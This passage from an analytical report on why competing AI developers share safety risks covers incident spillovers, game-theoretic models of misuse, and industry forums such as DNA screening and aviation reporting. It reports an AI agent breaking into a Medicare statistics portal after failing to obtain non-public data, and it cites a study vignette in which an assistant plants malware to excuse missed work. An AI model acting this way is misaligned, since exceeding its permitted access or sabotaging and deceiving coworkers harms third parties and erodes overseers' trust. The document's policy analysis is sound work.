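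The evidence on product recalls is less settled. Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman (1985) found that drug and car recalls cost shareholders of both the company responsible and its competitors. George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly (1988) re-examined the car recalls and found little effect on either group. Routine failures may affect competitors too little to measure, even if a disaster like Bhopal has a measurable effect.

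The effect on rivals also depends on the structure of the industry. Larry Lang and René Stulz (1992) found that when a company announced its bankruptcy, its competitors' shares lost about 1% of their value on average. In concentrated industries with little debt, though, competitors gained. A bankruptcy differs from a safety incident, but either one is bad news about the whole industry and leaves customers for competitors to win.

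Frontier AI has few leading firms, and many customers can switch models quickly, so an incident that frightens one developer's customers favours its rivals. A company that learns that one chatbot leaks its documents would probably try another before giving up chatbots. But customers may have little reason to leave if the incident harms someone else. Passengers leave an airline after a crash because they could have been on the plane, whereas the people who pay for an AI agent may suffer no harm when it breaks into a stranger's computer. The damage to the industry is then more likely to come from governments, and a competitor can't offset it by attracting new customers.

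### Whether people judge all AI by one system

If people see AI systems as very similar, trouble with one should lower their opinion of the rest. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) tested this in *The AI Double Standard*, using two online experiments with US adults. Participants read a short story about an assistant at a workplace with an important deadline. In one version, the assistant followed standard procedure and downloaded specialised software. In the other, it downloaded malicious software so it could use the damage as an excuse for falling behind, and this disrupted its coworkers' work.

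The first experiment had 720 participants. Half of the stories were about a chatbot and half about a human personal assistant. Participants then rated the assistant and its group (chatbot assistants or human assistants in general). One scale, from 1 to 7, measured how likely they thought each was to act immorally, for example by breaking the law after an authority figure had told it not to.

The second experiment had 684 participants and made the assistant less typical of its group. The assistant had a name, Ezal, and participants rated both AIs and humans in general. The table shows the average ratings for immoral behaviour. Higher numbers mean a worse opinion.

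| Whom participants rated | After the neutral story | After the immoral story |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: the chatbot in the story | 2.63 | 4.53 |
| Chatbot assistants in general | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human assistants in general | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| Experiment 2: Ezal, as an AI | 2.38 | 5.17 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

In the first experiment, one assistant's misconduct damaged the reputation of its whole group, and whether the assistant was a chatbot or a human made no statistically significant difference. The kind of story accounted for about 13% of the variation in the group ratings that other factors left unexplained. In the second, misconduct by an AI still counted against all AIs, while misconduct by a human barely changed the rating of humans. This difference was clear but small, at about 4% of the variation on the same measure. The rating of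 AIs in general rose by 1.1 points, about two-fifths as much as the rating of Ezal.

The "double standard" is that participants' opinions of AIs changed more than their opinions of humans. Even after reading about a malicious AI, they still thought AIs in general were less likely to behave immorally than humans in general. The larger change may have been reasonable. People know thousands of other humans and hardly any AI systems, so one more example should teach them more about AI. Manoli and colleagues similarly suggest that people see AIs as a uniform group and lack the experience to tell them apart, but they did not test this.

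Participants in the two experiments did not rate companies, choose or pay for products, or vote on laws, and they were not told who had made the assistant in the stories. A person could trust AI less after an incident and still think that one developer is much safer than another. Participants also gave their ratings right after reading about deliberate sabotage, which is worse than most real failures and would have been fresher in their minds than most news.

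Manoli and colleagues also review research that bears more directly on the question. Longoni and colleagues ran 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, about mistakes in government welfare programmes. People generalised an AI's mistake to other AIs with similar duties more than they generalised a human's mistake to other humans. In an experiment by Stuart and Kneer with 513 participants, however, people blamed an AI less for a harmful outcome than they blamed a human or a corporation. One explanation Manoli and colleagues mention is that people look for someone behind the machine to hold responsible. People might therefore distrust AI in general and still blame one company. That would be better for safety, because the company at fault would bear a loss of its own on top of the one it shares with its rivals.

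### The Medicare portal

A real incident occurred early on 19 June 2026 in Canberra (still 18 June in the United States). An OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a government institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. The timeline comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament.

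OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing what it described as billions of test and training runs. It told Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 10 September by emailing an address for security tips from the public. Late disclosure raises a separate conflict of interest. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the direct implications "minor" but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

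The political attention soon spread beyond OpenAI. An Australian Senate inquiry asked OpenAI's Altman and Anthropic's Amodei to appear (Stan, *Australian inquiry asks Altman and Amodei to testify*, 2026). Neither company attended a hearing on 1 October (The Straits Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing on October 1*, 2026). Days later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft sent representatives to Australia to face a parliamentary inquiry (The Queenslander, *AI giants fly in as safety, copyright debates heat up*, 2026).

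On 10 November the government announced rules for every frontier developer operating in the country. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) lists duties to allow independent evaluation of models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and notify the government rapidly of incidents. A new regulator would enforce them with significant penalties. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* reports that developers would also have to publish safety frameworks, and describes the package as the government's response to the June breach.

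That description overstates the incident's role. Albanese had announced mandatory national AI standards on 15 July, eight weeks before OpenAI told the government about the incident. In that speech, *AI in Australia's interests*, he promised to bring legislation to parliament early in 2027. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* interprets the speech as a move from voluntary to mandatory rules. The government had also planned its AI Safety Institute, which will carry out the independent evaluations, as the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* explains. The parliamentary scrutiny had earlier origins too, since Clayton Utz's *From Principles to Power Points* mentions a Senate inquiry into data centres and AI in July.

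The contents of the rules changed much more than the decision to have them. The July plan dealt mainly with where companies could build data centres, how much power and water the centres could use, and whether developers could train models on Australian books and music. *AI in Australia's interests*, the accompanying release from Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, mentions safety requirements but no duty to report incidents or submit models for evaluation. Albanese said in his speech that the government did not aim to legislate for every possible risk. A separate list of consumer priorities from the Attorney-General's Department included a legal duty on AI companies to build in safety, so some safety rules were probably coming anyway.

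The link is clearest for incident reporting. On 24 September the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) launched a review of how the government had handled the breach. According to PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, the review was partly meant to inform the AI standards already in development, and reporting requirements came first on its list of subjects. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate and recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines. The government accepted all 18 recommendations. The breach probably also made the regulator and the model evaluations more likely, but other disclosures that summer and autumn pushed in the same direction.

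Some of those disclosures came from Anthropic. The review mentions comparable incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic outside Australia, and The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) attributes the growing unease about AI to hacking incidents involving both companies. Because Anthropic had incidents of its own, a developer with none would be a better example of spillover from OpenAI's mistake, and that developer would face the same duties in Australia.

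The government's reasons also fit the Three Mile Island case better than a case in which the public can't tell companies apart. Ministers knew whose agent had entered the portal. The review argued for broader action because advanced AI systems in general will probably remain hard to predict, monitor and control. That is a reason for general rules even if everyone agrees that one company was at fault.

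The new duties may not hurt every developer. A company that already lets outsiders test its models would have little more to do if testing became mandatory, while a less careful rival would have to catch up. In the payoff table, such a rule reduces both the careful firm's exposure and its rival's advantage. A careful developer might even welcome a law that follows someone else's incident, if the rules are sensible. Its caution protects it much less if the rules are badly designed or if governments respond by restricting AI altogether.

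OpenAI seems to have faced little legal penalty. When reporters asked whether it had avoided criminal charges because it had not technically broken the law, Albanese did not answer directly, Information Age reported. So far the legal consequences resemble the example in which four firms split the blame, with general duties for all and little extra for the firm that caused the incident. One proposal in the review would change this by making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by a model it had developed. The threat of prosecution would give each developer its own reason to be careful.

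### Preparing for a backlash

AI executives appear to believe a bad enough incident would hurt them all. In October 2026, Anadolu Agency's *AI firms prepare for backlash over potential catastrophic event* relayed an Axios report that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately preparing for the political and public reaction to such an event. They feared a major cyberattack using AI that could disrupt banks, internet access, electricity or water. Industry insiders thought one could happen within 6 to 12 months and lead to calls for strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI development.

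A halt would be the strongest kind of spillover, because it would stop the careful firm's business as well as the careless one's. The report is second-hand and rests on private conversations, and executives who want lighter rules may have reasons to warn of an overreaction. Still, their fear is consistent with the share-price studies, in which the clearest spillover followed disasters that made people doubt a whole technology.

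By November there were signs of a wider loss of trust. Pandey (2026), in *AI's four colliding crises*, links it to security incidents, but also to anger over data centres, doubts about the industry's spending and scandals among its leaders. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Anthropic's projected stock market valuation was about $600 billion lower than investors had imagined a few months earlier. That drop doesn't measure what OpenAI's incidents cost Anthropic, because technology shares were falling generally and Anthropic had security incidents of its own.

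How the companies respond to their fear matters more for a safety norm than the fear itself. According to Anadolu Agency, they were preparing for proposals in Congress such as mandatory emergency kill switches, and trying to shape future US legislation. A company can reduce its expected loss from a rival's incident by helping to prevent the incident or by softening the reaction to it. Lobbying and public relations may be cheaper than prevention, and they don't require a company to trust its competitors or show them how its models work. If they succeed, each firm will lose less from any incident in the industry, including one caused by its own carelessness.

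## Preventing misuse when firms face the same attackers

A developer that makes fewer mistakes causes fewer accidents, whatever its rivals do. Misuse is different because an attacker can choose which firm's model to use. Someone who wants help with malicious software can try several chatbots and use the one that refuses least. A careful developer may therefore keep its own model out of an attack without making the attack any less likely, and it is still harmed if the attack leads the public to distrust all AI.

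### How separate efforts combine

Economists traditionally assumed that the level of a public good is the sum of what each person contributes, a case that Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* calls total effort. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that sometimes only the smallest contribution counts, as with the links of a chain, and sometimes only the largest. Varian illustrates all three cases with the defence of a city. The city's safety may depend on the total work the builders put into a wall, on the wall's lowest point or, if there are several walls, on the highest one.

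| Case | Protection depends on | Example in AI | Who sets the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | The sum of all efforts | Public trust | The firm with the most to gain for its cost |
| Weakest link | The smallest effort | Safeguards against a determined attacker | The firm with the least to gain for its cost |
| Best shot | The largest effort | A published safety technique | The firm with the most to gain for its cost |

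The AI examples are approximate. Public trust fits the total-effort case if every incident damages it a little, but a single disaster could damage it more than all the small incidents together. A published technique fits the best-shot case because once one firm has released a good method for detecting misuse, a worse method from another firm adds little. Each firm would therefore rather let another firm pay for the research.

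Free riding is harder in the weakest-link case, because nobody can make up for what one firm leaves undone. Hirshleifer concluded that groups come closer to the ideal in this case than in the traditional case, and fall furthest short in the best-shot case. Laboratory results in Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* strongly supported this conclusion.

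But the players in those experiments moved in turn. Varian shows that this helps because the first player can make a serious effort and expect the second, who can see it, to match it. If both choose at once, each may do little because it expects little from the other. Developers are often closer to choosing at once, because they can't see much of each other's safeguards. They also don't know how strong a safeguard has to be. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, found that this kind of uncertainty does the most harm in weakest-link groups.

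Firms also differ in how much they care about preventing misuse. In Varian's model, if members' costs differ, adding members makes a system more reliable when reliability depends on their total effort. It makes the system less reliable when reliability depends on the weakest link, because each newcomer might be weaker than all the existing members.

### Why a careful firm's extra effort may achieve nothing

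Suppose an attacker would succeed with probability 0.1 using developer A's model, 0.1 using B's and 0.6 using C's. The attacker picks C. If A halves its probability to 0.05, the attacker still picks C and succeeds with probability 0.6. If these were instead the chances of an accident at each firm, A's improvement would cut the expected number of accidents from 0.8 to 0.75.

The result depends on what the attacker knows and how many times they can try.

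| What the attacker does | Chance of success | If A halves its figure | If C halves its figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the easiest model | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Tries all three models | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Picks a model at random | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Now suppose that a successful attack costs the developer whose model was used 100, and each of the other two 25 in lost trust. If the attacker picks the easiest model, which is C's, C expects to lose 60 and the others 15 each. A would save nothing by halving the chance that an attack using its own model succeeds. If C halved that chance for its model, it would save 30 and the other two would save 7.5 each, or 45 in total. But if the improvement cost 40, C would not pay for it alone. A and B could together give C slightly more than 10, and all three would be better off. A careful firm may therefore prevent more misuse by helping a careless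 rival, for instance by giving it a filter that works, than by strengthening its own model again.

A still has a reason to maintain its safeguards, because the attacker would switch to A if A's figure rose above 0.6. But a firm no longer has that incentive once it is clearly a harder target than another firm.

The example also treats the three models as equally useful. A more capable model may give an attacker the best chance of success even if it refuses more often, so the leading developers' safeguards could matter a great deal against the most difficult attacks.

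Openly downloadable models limit what those safeguards can achieve. Users can run such a model on their own computers and retrain it to stop refusing. The developer can't monitor them or cut them off. If an open model offers a 0.4 chance of success, C can reduce the overall risk from 0.6 only to 0.4. The open model also increases C's private gain and shrinks the common gain. If C halved its figure, it would save 50 instead of 30, because the attacker would switch to the open model, but each rival would save only 5 instead of 7.5.

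As open models improve, attackers can do more without using closed ones. Safeguards on a more capable closed model then mainly delay misuse, which is valuable if others use the time to prepare. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies warned in a letter that organisations had only months to get ready for AI-enabled attacks. They called for "collective action" during a "limited window to strengthen cyber defenses", as reported in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

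### When a few firms can bring in the rest

A firm's precautions may also be worth less to it when others take none. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. Terrorists had checked the bomb in at Malta with an airline that had minimal security, and staff in Frankfurt and London didn't inspect it because they assumed someone had done so at the start. *Interdependent Security* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004) uses the case to introduce a general model of risks that depend on other people's precautions as well as one's own.

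In the main example, three airlines transfer bags to one another. Screening stops any bomb that enters through an airline's own check-in, but not one in a transferred bag. An airline loses 1,000 if a bomb destroys its plane. Without screening, airlines 1 and 2 each have a 0.1 chance per trip of loading a bomb that destroys their own plane, and a 0.1 chance of passing one to each of the other airlines. Airline 3 is more dangerous, with a 0.2 chance of loading a bomb that destroys its own plane and a 0.3 chance of passing one to each of the others.

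| | Cost of screening | Value of screening if nobody else does it | Expected loss if nobody screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines 1 and 2 | 85 each | 63 each | 433 each |
| Airline 3 | 200 | 162 | 352 |

For airline 1, removing a 0.1 chance of losing 1,000 would normally be worth 100. But screening its own bags doesn't help if a transferred bomb destroys the plane anyway. The chance that neither of the other airlines passes on a bomb is 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63, so screening is worth only 63. Screening costs 85, so airline 1 doesn't do it. The others don't either, although all three would lose far less if everyone did.

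If airline 3 starts screening, the value of screening to airlines 1 and 2 rises to at least 90, and both start screening too. Heal and Kunreuther call this tipping. Airlines 1 and 2 would each save 348, so they could easily pay airline 3 the slightly more than 38 it would need to make screening worthwhile. The firms to persuade are those that endanger the others most. Under the model's assumptions, the smallest group that can tip the rest also needs the smallest payment.

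The tipping result is encouraging for safety norms, but it depends on a plane being destroyed only once. If losses from separate incidents simply add up, one firm's precautions don't change the value of another's, so no tipping occurs. Losses from most AI incidents probably do add up, since a company harmed by a rival's data leak can still be harmed by its own. The airline example fits better if a single disaster would lead governments to halt the whole industry, because a second disaster would then add little to the firms' losses. *Interdependent Security*, an earlier paper by the same economists (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003), also describes a less hopeful possibility, in which the incentive to invest in protection can approach zero as the number of unprotected firms grows.

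Tipping can also happen because attackers move to less protected targets. Heal and Kunreuther compare this to burglar alarms, which send burglars to other houses. As more firms protect themselves, the rest become more likely targets and have more reason to invest in protection. This is harder to apply to AI because an attacked airline loses its own plane, while most of the harm from a misused model falls on someone else. A careless developer that attracts the attackers has little reason to change unless people can trace the misuse to its model and make it pay for the harm. The developer of an open model may not even learn of the misuse.

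Courts could give developers a financial reason to take care, but the form of liability matters. Varian shows that making one party compensate another for any failure doesn't generally work in the weakest-link case, because everyone's care is needed and a party that expects full compensation has no reason to be careful. A negligence rule works better, because a court sets a standard of care and only parties that fall below it pay damages. The Australian proposal to prosecute developers that fail to take reasonable steps has a similar form.

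### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order have faced this kind of attacker for two decades. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) recounts that in 2006 a reporter for The Guardian had a segment of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat. Three years later, five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Together they made 80% of all synthesised genes, according to the trade publication GEN. In the announcement, carried by Bionity as *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, the chief executive of one of the companies said the industry's growth "depends on an impeccable safety record", which is almost exactly what Askell and colleagues mean by shared upside.

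Members agree to check both the sequence in each order and the customer who placed it. Their protocol sets common rules for what counts as a dangerous match, when to investigate further and what records to keep. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) explains that the protocol was partly meant to reduce "venue shopping", in which a buyer tries one seller after another until one doesn't check. Companies must show they can screen before they join, but EBRC notes that they don't have to pass another test later.

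The consortium has lasted 17 years and attracted large Chinese companies, including BGI, although China has no national screening rules. Its members hold more than half of the world's gene synthesis capacity, according to AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026). However, an attacker needs only one seller that doesn't screen. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known providers have publicly identifiable screening. Some of the others may screen without advertising it, but many operate in countries that have no screening rules.

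Sellers outside the arrangement can also undercut those inside it. Zakaria and colleagues describe a free-rider problem in which sellers with little or no screening offer lower prices and faster delivery. Responsible companies bear the cost of screening, but the least strict seller's screening limits how much protection it provides.

Membership doesn't guarantee good screening either. Zakaria and colleagues cite a test in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Of 38 providers, 36 shipped enough to reconstruct its genome. IGSC members did hardly better than non-members, with 12 of 13 failing compared with 24 of 25. The test suggests that agreeing on a protocol and testing applicants once was not enough to keep the checks effective, especially as techniques for evading them improved. One test can't show how many real attackers the consortium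 has deterred.

By 2026 many in the industry wanted screening to be required by law rather than left to each company. Gammack, the chief executive of a DNA company, asks in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* for "a level playing field that makes responsible behavior mandatory". In June, leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI companies have good reason to support it, because screening by DNA sellers works whichever model an attacker has used, including an open one, and the DNA industry pays for it.

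In November the White House issued a policy that requires recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy DNA only from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that suppliers must use screening tools verified by a government institute, which will also test the suppliers with simulated attacks. Once the policy takes full effect in October 2027, careful companies will be less likely to lose federally funded customers to careless competitors, because those customers can't buy from uncertified suppliers. But suppliers with only private customers will still have little reason to pay for screening, and an attacker can buy from them.

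If some sellers will always be careless, it helps when attackers don't know which ones. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* sets four goals for 2030. One is that a bad actor can't easily identify which companies might let an order through, and another is that more than 80% of companies screen both orders and customers. In the example with three developers, the attacker's chance of success fell from 0.60 to 0.27 when they had to pick at random, and A's extra effort could again reduce that chance.

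But secrecy prevents customers and regulators from identifying and rewarding careful companies. It would also be harder to achieve in AI, because an attacker can compare all the chatbots in an afternoon, whereas ordering DNA requires paying, waiting and giving a delivery address.

### How banks share warnings

Banks also face common attackers, and since 1999 they have warned one another through the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC). It began a year after a US presidential directive encouraged industries that run critical infrastructure to share information about threats. A bank that discovers a fraudulent email campaign or new malicious software can report the details, anonymously if it prefers. The centre's analysts check reports and circulate warnings, colour-coded to show how widely recipients may share them. Other banks can then block the same attack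 before it reaches them. When attackers flooded the websites of large US banks with traffic in 2012, the centre raised its threat level and members exchanged technical details.

The bank that makes a report spends staff time on it and may worry about embarrassment or lawsuits, while the benefit goes to everyone else. A member may therefore prefer to read other banks' warnings and write none. Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn modelled this choice in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003). They found that sharing lets each firm reach a given level of security for less money, but that without further incentives each firm will try to benefit from the others' spending and hold back its own information.

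Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose were more optimistic in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005). In their model, sharing is more valuable for larger firms and in more competitive industries, and it increases alongside investment in security. This suggests that large firms will share information and small ones will only receive it. A large bank, for example, sees many attacks, employs people to analyse them and has the most to gain from a working network, while a small bank may have little to report.

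A single good report can protect every member of a threat-sharing network, so the network is closer to a best-shot problem than a weakest-link one. It can survive many members who listen but don't report, if a few large ones find reporting worthwhile. In the DNA market, by contrast, one company that doesn't screen gives an attacker a way around all the others. But the silent members have little reason to start reporting as the network grows. Heal and Kunreuther make a similar point about research. When firms can learn from one another's discoveries, each firm's investment makes the others less inclined to invest, so investment by a few doesn't tip the rest into investing.

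AI developers can share warnings too, and some do so through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Reporting that a particular group is using chatbots to write malware should give away few commercial secrets. It is more sensitive to share how someone got past a model's safeguards, because rivals learn about a weakness in the product.

### The cryptography statement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that they were withholding dangerous findings. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and are not an immediate threat to the public. Newer US standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, do not have these weaknesses.

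The companies restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods, the exact dates of discovery and the names of the affected algorithms. They also said they were adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. In July, by contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described two other attacks in detail, because neither affected any system in use.

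Both firms probably gained from acting together. One company's silence protects nobody if the other publishes, and the prestige of publishing first tempts each to do so. The joint statement reduced that temptation by letting both take credit for a discovery without revealing it. Both also depend on the cryptography in question, and they plan to replace it in their own systems by mid-2027 instead of several years from now.

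The statement also had an immediate benefit. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that the companies coordinated with the US government after a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’*, took the statement as a strong sign that encryption was not about to collapse.

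The episode is limited evidence of a norm between competitors. The companies consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, so nobody can tell what they would have done on their own. Each also had its own reasons to avoid becoming the source of an attack on the internet.

Other developers receive no method to test their models against and no commitment to sign. The statement acknowledges that "American labs are not the only research labs". Two companies found weaknesses independently, so a third could too, and it might publish them, sell them or release a model that can find them. Anthropic and OpenAI can delay this only where their own staff and models are involved. They therefore urge everyone to move quickly to the newer standards, which would protect a system from these weaknesses whichever developer's model an attacker used.

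## How cross-company forums build shared understanding

Anthropic and OpenAI could make a joint statement about cryptography because researchers at both companies had found weaknesses and each company knew the other had. Usually only one company learns of a danger at first. Its rivals can't guard against a danger they haven't heard of, and the company can't tell whether they would take it seriously.

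In 2019, OpenAI wanted safety standards to be based on a shared understanding of AI systems. Developers have a shared understanding when they know the same facts about what goes wrong, use the same terms and measures to describe it, and have common knowledge that they see the problem the same way. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on.

### What each part changes

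Facts change what a firm believes its payoffs are. In the race experiment described earlier, firms gain from mutual safety only if the probability of disaster is above about 13%. If rivals' reports of near misses raise a firm's estimate from 5% to 20%, the firm starts to see a shared upside, although the danger hasn't changed. But a firm that feared a 20% risk and learns that it is 5% loses a reason to be careful.

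Sharing facts helps most when failures are rare. Suppose a flaw causes a near miss at each of six developers once every five years on average. In a given year, a single developer has an 18% chance of seeing one. If all six tell one another, each has a 70% chance of learning of at least one.

Common terms and measures help a firm see whether its rivals are cooperating. In the repeated game, a firm that defects gets *c* until the others notice and *d* from then on. If they notice after *n* rounds, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

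*w*ⁿ ≥ (*c* − *a*) / (*c* − *d*)

With *a* = 3, *c* = 5 and *d* = 1, the firm must give the future a weight of at least 0.50 to keep following the norm if its rivals would notice a violation after one round, 0.71 if they would notice after two and 0.84 if they would notice after four. A standard test that quickly exposes weakened safeguards can therefore sustain a norm among less patient firms. If each developer chooses its own tests, outsiders can't tell whether a better result comes from a safer model or an easier test.

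Common knowledge affects whether firms trust each other enough to cooperate. Suppose two firms are in the stag hunt, and each will cooperate only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do so. Both have read the same alarming evidence, but each thinks there is only a 40% chance that the other has read it. Each also expects a firm that hasn't read it to defect. The chance of cooperation therefore looks to each firm like 40% at most, so both defect, even though both know enough to want cooperation. If they discuss the evidence in the same room, each learns that the other has read it and no longer has that reason to defect.

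In theory, private messages are a poor substitute for meetings. In *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed that two perfectly rational players may never act together if they confirm their plan through messages that can get lost, however many confirmations arrive. Real people would probably act after two or three. But a meeting can reduce trust if it reveals that nobody else is worried.

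### What a forum does with a report

A company that describes its own failure helps its competitors more than itself, just as a bank does when it reports an attack. A forum therefore has to reduce the downsides of reporting or offer companies something in return.

A member company first describes an event in a standard form that covers what happened, under what conditions, and how people noticed it. Near misses are especially useful because they are more common than accidents and carry less legal risk. A third party that doesn't compete with the company and can't punish it then removes names and other details that would reveal the source.

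A forum's rules determine who may read its members' reports. Members are more open when the audience is small, but more companies then remain unaware of the danger. Members will also stop reporting unless they get something in return, such as a warning, a fix or a comparison with the average. Some forums let only contributors read the reports, to discourage free riding.

The law has to protect the exchange of reports. Members want to know that a regulator won't use a report to fine them, that a plaintiff or journalist can't easily obtain it, and that competition authorities won't mistake the forum for a cartel.

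Risk Salon, a series of events for fraud and risk staff, is much less formal. OpenAI gave it as its example of shared upside, and thought people came to these open discussions mainly because they all gain from better ways to reduce risk. That is plausible for fraud, because a criminal who succeeds against one online shop will probably try the next, and a shop rarely wins customers when a rival is defrauded. Informal talk can spread news of a trick quickly, but it doesn't by itself produce a record that absent companies can use, or a count of how often the trick occurs.

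Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of Risk Salon, so it is an example of the idea but doesn't show that such forums work. Fraud is also easier to discuss than AI safety, because fraud staff mostly describe crimes against their company, while an AI developer may have to describe harm its own model caused to others.

### Fifty years of reports from pilots

US aviation has the best-known system for collecting such admissions, and it grew out of a near miss that one airline didn't share with others. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance to approach the airport. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn TWA's.

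The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a safety reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the reports in 1976 as a neutral party. Pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can tell NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) about anything unsafe, including their own errors. Analysts with aviation experience read each report and may call the reporter for details. They return the part of the form with the reporter's name as a receipt, and remove other identifying details. NASA then alerts the FAA or others to urgent hazards, and publishes a newsletter and a searchable database.

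In return, the FAA promises not to fine reporters or suspend their licences over an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days and meet a few other conditions. The promise doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The reports benefit the public, but even a pilot who cares nothing for other people's safety has a reason to file one, because the receipt may save their licence.

NASA has received more than two million reports, recently about 100,000 a year, and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. The numbers suggest that people trust the system, but they don't measure how common each danger is, because a pilot who has broken a rule has more to gain from reporting than one who has noticed a badly lit runway.

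A newer programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), helps to fill that gap. Since 2007, airlines have contributed flight recordings and their employees' safety reports to a system that MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, operates for the FAA. More than 40 airlines take part, covering nearly all US airline flights. Because the recordings include uneventful flights, analysts can calculate rates such as how often planes come in to land too fast. Each airline can compare its own rate with the average but can't see a named competitor's rate. The programme therefore gives airlines common facts and measures, but they can't use it to identify a careless rival and rely on the FAA to deal with one.

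### How much credit the aviation team deserves

Somebody also has to use the data to make flying safer. In the late 1990s the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), aiming to cut the risk of death on US airlines by 80% in ten years. The team studied past accidents, looked for shared causes and rated possible remedies by how much they would help and how practical they were. Members then adopted the chosen remedies, mostly voluntarily, and the team tracked their progress.

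By 2008 the risk had fallen by 83%. The FAA attributes this to the team's work together with new aircraft, regulations and other activities, so the figure doesn't measure the team's effect alone. Flying had also been getting safer for decades. If the risk would have fallen by 5% a year without any of this work, it would have dropped by 40% over the ten years, and the actual risk in 2008 was 72% below that level. If it would have fallen by 10% a year, the actual risk was 51% below the expected level. In either case, regulators and manufacturers deserve part of the credit for the additional reduction.

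Terrain warning systems, one important remedy, show how hard it is to divide the credit. They compare a plane's position with a digital map and alert the crew if the plane is about to fly into the ground. A manufacturer had developed an improved system by the mid-1990s, and some airlines started to install it early. CAST included it in its plan, and an FAA rule made it compulsory for most airliners by 2005. CAST probably helped the industry choose the right problems and solve them sooner, but it can't take credit for all the lives the warnings saved.

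Fatal crashes are also so rare that a single one can change how safe flying appears. After February 2009, no crash of a US airliner killed more than one passenger until January 2025, when an army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport and killed 67 people. Two months later, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, reported that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other near the airport 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The FAA already had the data but had not closed the helicopter route.

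### How banks pool their losses

Banks share data on their losses through ORX, an association that a group of large banks founded in 2002. Members report losses of €20,000 or more from causes such as fraud, failed systems, lawsuits and staff mistakes. They use common definitions for the type of event, the line of business and the amount. ORX removes the banks' names and returns the pooled data to the members that contributed. It now has more than 100 members, and its database contains hundreds of thousands of losses worth hundreds of billions of euros.

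Few banks have had enough huge losses of their own to estimate how likely the next one is. From the mid-2000s, international banking rules also required banks that calculated their own capital needs for such losses to use outside loss data, which gave them another reason to join the data-sharing group ORX. Regulators later abandoned those calculations, but ORX continued, which suggests that members value the data even when no rule requires it.

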